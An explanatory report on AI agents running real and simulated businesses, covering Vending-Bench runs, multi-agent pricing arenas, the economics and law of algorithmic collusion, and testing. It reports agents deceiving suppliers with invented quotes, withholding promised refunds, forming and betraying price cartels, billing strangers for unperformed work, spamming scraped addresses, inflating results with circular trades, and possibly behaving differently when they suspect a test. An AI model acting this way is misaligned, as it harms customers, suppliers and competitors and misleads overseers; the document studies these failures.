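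A minimum price in the checkout software would also have prevented many of the losses, including those on the cubes and the newsroom's free goods. But it would not have stopped Cash from granting refunds. The firm would also have to decide who may change the minimum, and the forged minutes were an attack on that kind of authority. A shop assistant who received them could have phoned the owner. An agent needs a similar way to check, such as a list of authorised people that customers cannot edit.

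The invitation also explains only some of the failures. Claudius invented a payment account, Luna lost its attendance policy, and Mona bought the gloves without anyone tricking them. A shop with thousands of customers will have some dishonest ones without inviting them. A few of them will have more to gain than a bag of chips, and they may be more persistent than the journalists, who had other work to do.

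Sources also disagree about how much Luna does alone. SFGATE's reporter wrote that humans still have to approve any decision it makes. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, replies that the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed work schedules without approval, and that it asked its human board for help when a checkout tool broke. The two accounts may describe different kinds of decision, since people did review the dismissal. Any mistake that a person catches makes the agent look more reliable than it would be alone.

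In September 2026, Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, the platform it uses to run its shops. Pion gives an AI agent access to a business's email, phone and bank account. Other firms can now join a waiting list to have such agents run their businesses, but they may not have Andon Labs' staff to read the logs and remind the agent of its rules.

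## Vending-Bench and a simulated year in business

Andon Labs has only one Andon Market, but a simulation can run the same business many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation that Andon Labs built to test whether agents can keep a simple business going for months.

### A vending machine and $500

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them orders, and tells a second agent to do physical jobs such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row.

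The suppliers are modelled on real companies, and GPT-4o writes their replies using web research about what each one sells. A formula simulates customers' purchases. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of 1.5, for example, charging $2.20 for a drink with a reference price of $2 cuts sales by 15%. The software then adjusts for the weather, the day, the month and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise. The formula does not include how the agent has treated its customers.

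At each step, the model receives the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). It can save older information in a scratchpad, in a store of labelled entries, or in a database that it can search by meaning. Its score is its final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

### How the early runs collapsed

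Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who played for five hours reached $844.05, but got through only 67 simulated days. But Sonnet was unreliable. Its worst result was $476, it sold nothing in at least one run, and its net worth grew in only three of the five. By the pass^k formula used in Tau-bench, the chance that two runs would both make money is about 30%.

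Collapses usually began when the agent tried to fill the machine with goods that had not yet arrived. It read the arrival date in a supplier's email and tried that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. When the attempt failed, the agent only had to wait, but it looked for a complicated explanation instead.

In one run, Sonnet announced after such a failure that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When prompted to continue its mission, it replied that "the business is dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money for goods that had in fact arrived, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages.

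A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned its business, but hundreds of messages later it read the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. Most runs did not recover, probably because a model continues from the text it receives, and after a few alarmed messages that text is mostly about a disaster.

### Whether a full memory was to blame

Models often do worse with longer inputs, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed when their 30,000-token context window filled up. They compared the average day each model's window became full with the average day its sales stopped. The correlation across nine models was only 0.17, so they concluded that growing input length could not fully explain the failures.

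This correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. Even that does not prove that a full window causes collapse, since an agent that does little each day takes longer both to fill its window and to collapse.

The results for individual models support the conclusion better. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its context window filled on day 32, while Sonnet's window filled on day 51 and it kept selling until day 102. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

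Forgetting may still have contributed to the later failures, because agents did not always use their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

### A harder year

Andon Labs' second version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. The agent is scored only on its final bank balance, and Epoch AI notes that each model's headline score is an average of five runs. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices, switch the goods they offered, deliver late or fail altogether, and customers ask for refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's context window is 69,000 tokens, and it pays $100 per million tokens for the text it writes.

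*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in February 2026, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16. Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 earned this alone, though Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) wrongly presents it as a result against rival agents.

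The leading models now keep the business going, but they are not yet excellent managers. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. *AutoVend* (2026), another test of agents that run vending machines, points out that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent did well or badly.

### Invented quotes and missing refunds

As agents got better at staying in business, Andon Labs began to find dishonesty in their records. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and noted that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

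Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. Claude World quotes an email in which the model called itself "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you". The email won it a 40% price cut, although it had been buying from that supplier's competitors and placed only one more order with the supplier. In addition, it cited rival quotes for chips, but those quotes did not appear anywhere in the simulation's data.

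Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, still joined price cartels, but less often, and that the company found none of the earlier deception. Opus 4.8 also made less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing distributor that did not exist. It also planned to supply a rival with stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

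A firm that switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 for its greater ability could therefore have ended up with an agent that lied to suppliers. Comparing the two agents' profits would not have revealed the lying, and might have made the new agent look like a success.

The agents had been told to make money, but a shop owner who gave a human manager the same instruction would still expect customers to get the refunds they had been promised. The instruction also doesn't explain why models behaved so differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a competitive version of the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, a small cost for an agent that finished with around $7,400.

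The simulation also made dishonesty less risky than in a real shop. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. Real customers could dispute the card payment, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere, and a real supplier would soon notice that the promised 500 units a month never came. Facing such consequences might make agents behave better, but may not be enough. The AI merchants that Yang and colleagues tested kept inventing product features even when complaints reduced their sales.

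### The Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, usually four agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can email each other and trade money or goods, but each is scored on its own profit. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to fix prices, and Futurism quotes its reaction: "My pricing coordination worked!" When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to propose price-fixing. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

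These agreements did not always last. Reece (2026) relays an account of a round in which agents were buying drinks for $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, undercutting every rival that kept the agreement. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later made similar proposals.

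These are the most striking cases, and they don't show how common such behaviour is. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 Arena runs with 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a false statement of fact. A language model classified the emails, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and the figure was 11.5% and 10.4% when two other models were the judges. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade such emails.

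About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion. In one, Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to match prices of $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water "to keep margins healthy for everyone". In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 treated this as a routine task, planning to order more stock and contact its rival about pricing "before checking my balance".

About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false statements of fact, many of which may have been mistakes. Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries between agents. Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments, all of which the agent could have checked in its bank records. In 73% of cases, it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The main judge found no case in which the agent's reasoning confirmed that a false statement was meant to mislead, but it saw only summaries of the reasoning.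 For 69 other emails that had passed as harmless, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something.

A false payment claim misleads the rival who receives it, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Software that compares each claim with the bank records would catch it in either case. Price-fixing needs a different remedy, because a proposal to fix prices can be entirely truthful and the software would not catch it.

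Bad behaviour also spread between agents. After a misaligned email from a rival, the odds that an agent's next email to that rival would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. If one email in ten would otherwise have been misaligned, that raises the share to about 15.5%. The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% for every 30 days of the simulated year. Li and colleagues could not establish why, but the agents may have settled into a routine after testing each other early on.

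### Whether the agents took it for a game

An agent that recognises a simulation might consider a false quote no more dishonest than a bluff in poker. Some models clearly did recognise the simulation. In one early run, o3-mini wrote, "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day". Sonnet's report to the FBI suggests that other models, at least at times, believed the business was real. Later models had more clues that the business was simulated. In the July Arena round, for example, the agents knew that their competitors were AIs, although human pseudonyms hid which models they were.

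These results may overstate how often the agents would cheat real people if the agents treated the simulation as a game. They may also understate it, because a model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would at work. Opus 5 may have reasoned about the Sherman Act because it was worried about the law, or because it was playing the part of someone who was.

An experiment with real money gives some reason not to dismiss the simulations. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that were each given $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and sent them spam.

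Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, but the recipients were real people. The experiment also casts doubt on how well agents stay active outside a simulation designed for them. Almost every agent put itself in sleep mode for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

### When the business loses money

In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested whether agents whose businesses are failing take risks they would otherwise refuse, as people may. The agents ran an economy of small businesses, many of which went bankrupt because the agents coordinated badly. The researchers then studied which tools agents used to recover their losses, and whether agents browsing the web would complete illegal purchases when the page gave little sign that the purchases broke the law.

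The researchers found that financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and that the ways to relieve this pressure were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. They first ran the experiments on older models and repeated them in December 2026 with 16 newer ones. Someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests from two of the newer models, so the results for those two are weak evidence about products that firms would ordinarily buy.

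The results for the Arena emails are more mixed. Li and colleagues found no clear link between falling revenue and misaligned emails, but their estimate was very imprecise. It was compatible with anything from a drop of almost three quarters in the odds of a misaligned email to more than a doubling. The odds were 1.58 times as high for agents that were low on stock, though this link was weaker when other models judged the emails. An agent short of stock needs favours from its rivals, which gives it a reason to mislead them, but it may also be too busy to check its facts.

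The two studies also differed in what agents could do. Hollbeck and colleagues offered struggling agents harmful ways to make money, whereas an Arena agent with falling sales could do little except write to suppliers and rivals. How an agent responds to losses may therefore depend heavily on what its tools allow. A firm can't rule out losses, but it can decide which websites its agent may visit and whom it may pay.

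*CoffeeBench* (2026), a test by Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, had six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades to make its results look better. Suppose a roaster sells $10,000 of beans to a rival and buys the same beans back for $10,000. Each can report $10,000 more in sales, although neither has earned anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part in GPT-6 Astra's trades, so whether the scheme went ahead depended on the counterparty.

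### Rules that drop out of the history

When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the software can discard the oldest messages, as Vending-Bench does, or have a model replace them with a summary. Both methods keep the system prompt if the software resends it at every step. But instructions the owner gives later are part of the history, so either method can lose them.

Suppose a shop's owner writes in March, "Ask me before any refund over $50." In April, the software shortens the March messages to "The owner set rules for refunds, and there have been no large ones," so the agent no longer has the limit. By June, a summary of that summary may leave out refunds altogether, because nobody has asked for one. A rule that rarely applies is easy to drop, even if it is the agent's most important one.

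If the software writes a summary every week and each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that the rule survives a year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. In a one-week test, the rule would almost always still be in place at the end.

The Arena provides evidence that agents lose track of facts in long runs. Li and colleagues found 70 false claims about goods agents had supposedly sent or received. No tool kept a record of past transfers, so the agents relied on their recent history and their notes. Unless the agents were lying, the false claims suggest that the history and notes were not reliable enough. An agent could lose track of an owner's instruction from months earlier in the same way, and Luna's attendance policy was at the same risk.

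A lasting rule is therefore safer in the system prompt or the payment software than in the agent's notes, which can also preserve bad practices. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 recorded avoiding refunds as a success. If the same agent had started a second year with that note, it would have had a written reason to keep refusing refunds.

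## Pricing agents that stop competing

The vending agents in the Arena fixed prices by email, and some immediately undercut the agreed price. Rival sellers can also keep prices high without sending a message, if each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists worked out when this is possible long before anyone used AI to set prices, starting from a game named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

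### One day of competition, or many

Suppose three shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $40. Each day, 30 customers want one, will pay up to $70, and go to whichever shop is cheapest. If the shops charge the same price, they share the customers equally. Someone who owned all three would charge $70, the monopoly price, and earn 30 × $30 = $900 a day.

If the shops compete for only one day, they cannot hold that price. At $70, each sells ten lamps and earns $300, but a shop that cuts its price to $69 sells 30 and earns $870. Its rivals then have a reason to charge $68, and the same reasoning applies at every price down to the $40 cost, even with only two shops. At $40, no shop can gain by changing only its own price, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

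Repetition makes a threat possible. Suppose every shop charges $70 until one undercuts, after which they all charge $40 forever. The threat is believable because once the others charge $40, a shop can do no better than charge $40 too. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth today. If *n* shops share a daily monopoly profit of *π*, keeping to the high price is worth

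*π*/*n* × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

A shop that undercuts by a penny gets almost all of *π* today and nothing afterwards. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *π*, which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Collusion can last only if the discount factor is at least 1/2 for two shops, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. With three shops and a discount factor of exactly 2/3, earning $300 a day forever is worth $900, the same as taking the whole market for one day. Each extra shop reduces the share a shop earns by colluding, but not the amount it can earn by cheating.

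The discount factor depends mostly on how long rivals take to respond. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison gave the example of fighter jets that a government orders once every 15 years. A company that undercuts its rival on such a contract faces no punishment for 15 years, so the threat hardly matters. Online shops can see a price cut within a day, and pricing software can respond to it in minutes.

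The formula predicts far more collusion than economists observe. Ellison pointed out that 0.99 is a realistic discount factor for a month, which would let 100 firms hold the monopoly price even if they took a month to notice a price cut. Such collusion is rare partly because sellers often can't tell whether a rival has cheated.

Suppose two suppliers quote private prices to a business. The business splits its order between them if their prices are equal, and orders nothing in one month out of ten. A supplier that receives no order doesn't know whether the customer needed nothing or the rival offered a secret discount. If it always assumed the customer needed nothing, the rival would secretly undercut it. In the model Ellison presented, the suppliers therefore start a price war after any month in which one of them receives no order, and later return to the high price. With a monthly discount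 factor of 0.95, a two-month war is just long enough to make undercutting unprofitable. A price war can be part of a working cartel, so a regulator who sees prices fall for a while cannot conclude that collusion has ended.

The theory also doesn't determine which outcome sellers will reach, because pricing at cost every day is an equilibrium of the repeated game too. Researchers have to run pricing agents against each other to find out.

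### Learning to collude by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing agents that stop competing, before language models could run a shop. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given what everyone charged in the previous round. The program starts by choosing prices at random, updates one entry after each round, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest expected profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

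Their products were not quite identical, so a slightly dearer seller kept some customers and the competitive price was above cost. For two sellers with a cost of $1, it was about $1.47, compared with a monopoly price of $1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where profits fell between these two benchmarks with what is in effect a collusion index:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit per seller, *π*ᴺ is the competitive profit and *π*ᴹ is the monopoly profit. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a single owner would.

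In Calvano and colleagues' main example, the index was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. High profits alone don't prove collusion, because badly designed programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the first program's price cut unprofitable in almost every case. As the theory predicts, programs that gave little weight to future profits earned much less, with an index of only 16% at a discount factor of 0.35.

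The collusion weakened but persisted in more complicated markets. The index was 76% when one seller's costs were half the other's, and 70% when demand varied widely at random. It fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random.

The main practical objection was that the programs were too slow. In one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if they set a price every five minutes. However, they started to raise prices well before that. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but real rivals may not behave like the simulated ones.

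### Two prompts for the same job

Language models do not need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation, retaliation or what kind of rival it faced.

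The researchers compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines. One repeated an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged the agent to try risky options and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. Agents with the first prompt also answered correctly when asked about the effect of lower prices, so the reminder seems to have changed what the agents focused on without giving them new information.

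Agents with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as a warning against drastic price drops, and let the agent choose again. It then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the notes alone, because a model's written reasons don't always match what drives its choices.

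Firms can't easily predict how rewording an agent's instructions will affect its pricing. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, which in theory should reduce collusion because sellers who care less about the future have less reason to collude. The average price was $1.69, the same as without the instruction, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Mentioning the future in the instruction may have led the agents to consider it more.

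When one firm used the first prompt and its rival used the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second prompt charged less than the other and earned more. A firm therefore has some reason to prefer the second, more competitive prompt, at least while its rival uses the first.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The newer model also colluded, but less than GPT-4, which had come close to the monopoly profit with the same prompt. GPT-5.2's average profit was 27.19, which is 43% of the way from the competitive profit of 22.29 to the monopoly profit of 33.75. Buyers paid an average of $1.79, compared with a competitive price of $1.47.

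### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic described a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and were each supposed to maximise their own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

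Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report how high the prices were. Identical prices are weak evidence on their own, because fully competitive shops would also charge identical prices, equal to their costs. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence, since sellers who intend to charge cost don't need a floor.

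*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes similar behaviour in a simulated auction. Models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors, although they were told only to maximise profit. One seller messaged the others to propose that they all ask for 63 in the next cycle. Agents that can message rivals may therefore need an explicit instruction not to discuss prices with them, like the one a firm would give its sales staff.

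Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to how similar its agents were. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so they can easily settle on a price without discussion. But similarity can also ruin cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, each agent could gain by betraying the others. The agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, so they all earned less.

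### Rivals that are not alike

Real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several such differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Patient agents valued the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, while the impatient agent ignored future profit.

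| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One agent that cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

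Differences in patience and data more than halved the price rise. Differences in model size had little effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A market is therefore not necessarily competitive just because its firms use models of different sizes.

The figures for larger markets understate how far prices rose above the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 for three sellers and $1.31 for five. The five agents' price was therefore about 15% above the competitive level, not 3%, even though it never settled. The three agents charged the full monopoly price for a market of three.

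People seem to find tacit collusion harder than pricing software does. According to research that Calvano and colleagues cite, people in laboratory markets often collude tacitly when there are two sellers, but rarely when there are three and almost never when there are four, though some newer experiments find more collusion. Software may therefore be able to collude in markets that have too many sellers for people to do so.

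The way a firm connects a model to its prices can matter as much as its choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical products, so the cheapest seller took the whole market. Pairs of agents kept prices high when the model read the raw history of everyone's prices and posted a new price every round. Prices moved towards cost when the model in each agent instead read a summary of past results every 25 rounds and gave the software probabilities for drawing prices. The second arrangement is also cheaper, because the firm pays for far fewer calls to the model.

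Mixed pairs did not always compete either. When an agent that saw all prices was paired with one that saw only its own results, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to stay just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win back some sales, then raised it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost this way, although they kept changing and the agents did not settle on a common price. A regulator that looked only for steady, identical prices could miss this pattern.

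Bichler and colleagues' results also suggest that language models aren't solely to blame. Most older learning programs they tested ended near the competitive price, but two copies of one common method stayed near the highest price allowed. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs had an index above 77% even with identical products. Collusion seems to depend on the program and its settings, so a firm can't assume that simpler software is safe.

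### From simulations to petrol stations

These experiments leave out much that makes collusion difficult. In the runs by Calvano, Fish and Keppo, each seller's costs stayed the same. A real shop may cut its price because its supplier did, and a rival that can't see the shop's costs may mistake the cut for cheating. Real sellers also offer thousands of products, and new competitors can enter when they see high profits.

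Evidence from real markets suggests that the concern is still justified. Many petrol stations in Germany adopted automatic pricing software from about 2017. According to Keppo and colleagues, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins (the difference between the price of petrol and its cost) rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. This fits tacit collusion better than the software simply finding a more profitable price, which should have benefited a station whatever its neighbours did.

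The evidence is indirect, however. Stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt together may also differ from others in ways that affect margins. And the software was not a language model, so the study cannot show how today's agents would behave.

Other field evidence is broader but weaker. Fish and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But those firms may have been growing more profitable anyway, or may have used AI to learn what each customer would pay. Some large firms, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, already use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to have produced much public data. For now, the petrol stations provide evidence that software can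 soften competition in a real market, while language models have been shown to do so in simulated ones.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

A buyer pays the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it, but an agreement greatly changes the sellers' legal position. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, note that the law treats collusion differently depending on whether it is explicit, tacit or a mixture. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough.

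The reason for this rule is practical. A petrol station operator can see the price across the road, and a court can hardly order them to ignore it. If high prices alone were illegal, judges would also have to decide what each firm should have charged.

Anthropic's two experiments fall on different sides of this line. In one, the agents exchanged messages about price floors, and sales managers who did the same would have formed an ordinary cartel. Firms whose agents did this might say that they neither wanted nor knew about the deal, and a court would then have to decide whether they had agreed to anything. Prosecutors are unlikely to be sympathetic. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In the other experiment, the agents matched prices on a public board and made no agreement that a prosecutor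 could point to.

European law covers somewhat more conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements and to "concerted practices", in which rivals cooperate through some form of contact instead of competing. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that an agency which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting or reporting the matter. By the same reasoning, a firm that finds a rival's price proposal in its agent's logs should distance itself from the proposal.

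The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a firm's pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control, so the firm remains liable for what the algorithm does. But EU law allows a firm to adapt its prices to what it sees its competitors doing or expects them to do. Two independent agents that read public prices and stop undercutting each other would ordinarily be acting lawfully.

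The UK's Competition Act 1998 bans agreements and concerted practices in similar terms. In 2016, the UK competition authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. Trod had used repricing software to carry out the deal. The software made the cartel easier to run, but the case was straightforward because people had made the agreement.

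British authorities can also investigate a whole market and order changes if competition in it works badly, without having to show that firms made an agreement. In 2014, after finding that cement producers' behaviour kept prices high, the authority at the time ordered Lafarge Tarmac to sell a plant so that a new competitor could enter. In principle, authorities could use the same power against pricing agents, for example by limiting the data the agents receive, without finding that anyone had broken the law.

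### RealPage and California's statute

Many rivals can also end up with similar prices because they all use recommendations from the same software. In 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to their rivals. By this account, the landlords did not need to talk to each other because each knew that the others were also sharing data with RealPage.

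Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage cannot use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. It must also accept a monitor and change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents or aligned their prices. The settlement included no fine or admission of wrongdoing.

Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the theory behind the case, because hiding a rival's past prices from one agent cut the price rise from 22% to 7%. Their experiment only partly matches the settlement, because it hid ordinary prices, which landlords usually advertise, rather than private lease data. It also restricted only one of the two agents, while the settlement applies to every landlord who uses RealPage. Hiding public prices from everyone might weaken collusion further, but it would also make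 offers harder for customers to compare.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in any industry. The term means a method, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes these cases easier to start, because a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

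The statute fits a shared service such as RealPage better than it fits separate agents. Two shops that hire the same pricing company could well be using a common algorithm. It is less clear whether two shops are doing so if each writes its own prompt for the same general-purpose model. The risk to buyers may be similar. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how relying on the same pre-trained model can help two sellers collude. Even if a court found that the shops shared an algorithm, someone would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

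### High prices without an agreement

Suppose the three lamp shops each buy a pricing agent, tell it to maximise long-run profit, and let it read the others' websites. Within a month, all three charge $70. Nobody has exchanged a message, shared private data or chosen the agent because rivals had it. Each agent keeps its price high because it predicts that the others would match a price cut. This is generally lawful in the United States, the EU and the UK, although customers pay $30 more for each lamp than they would under full competition.

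A small difference in the facts could change that. A law firm quoted by Fish and colleagues warns companies against adopting pricing software on the understanding that rivals will use it too and that it will stabilise prices. It also advises them not to publish how their pricing algorithms work, because regulators could treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. For example, if a shop announced that its agent would always match a price rise, a rival might raise its prices without ever replying to the announcement.

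Some old objections to banning tacit collusion are weaker for agents than for people. A court can order a firm to remove a rival's price from an agent's inputs or to change the agent's instructions, whereas it can't make a manager forget the price. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded when told to avoid collusion. Regulators can also run an agent in a simulated market before it reaches customers, which they can't do with a manager.

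Other objections remain strong. The researchers could calculate that $1.80 was 22% too high because they had written the formula for demand, but nobody has that formula for a real shop. An agent forbidden to react to rivals' prices also can't match their discounts, which is part of how competition lowers prices. Rules about the wording of prompts would be hard to write, because neither of Fish and colleagues' prompts asked for high prices, yet both produced them. Forbidding agents to discuss prices with rivals or use rivals' private data is easier, but the agents in the three lamp shops would have obeyed both rules.

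Authorities can also act before tacit collusion begins. Ivaldi and colleagues wrote about tacit collusion mainly in connection with mergers, which regulators can block if having fewer firms would make coordination easier. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators should also check whether a merger would make pricing objectives more alike. For instance, the new owner might replace an agent that prioritizes quick sales with a copy of its own more patient one.

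## How to test and watch an agent that works for months

Suppose a firm puts its service agent through 300 test conversations before launch and finds no failures. The agent may still fail sometimes, but the firm can calculate an upper bound on how often. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that fails more often than this would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 conversations.

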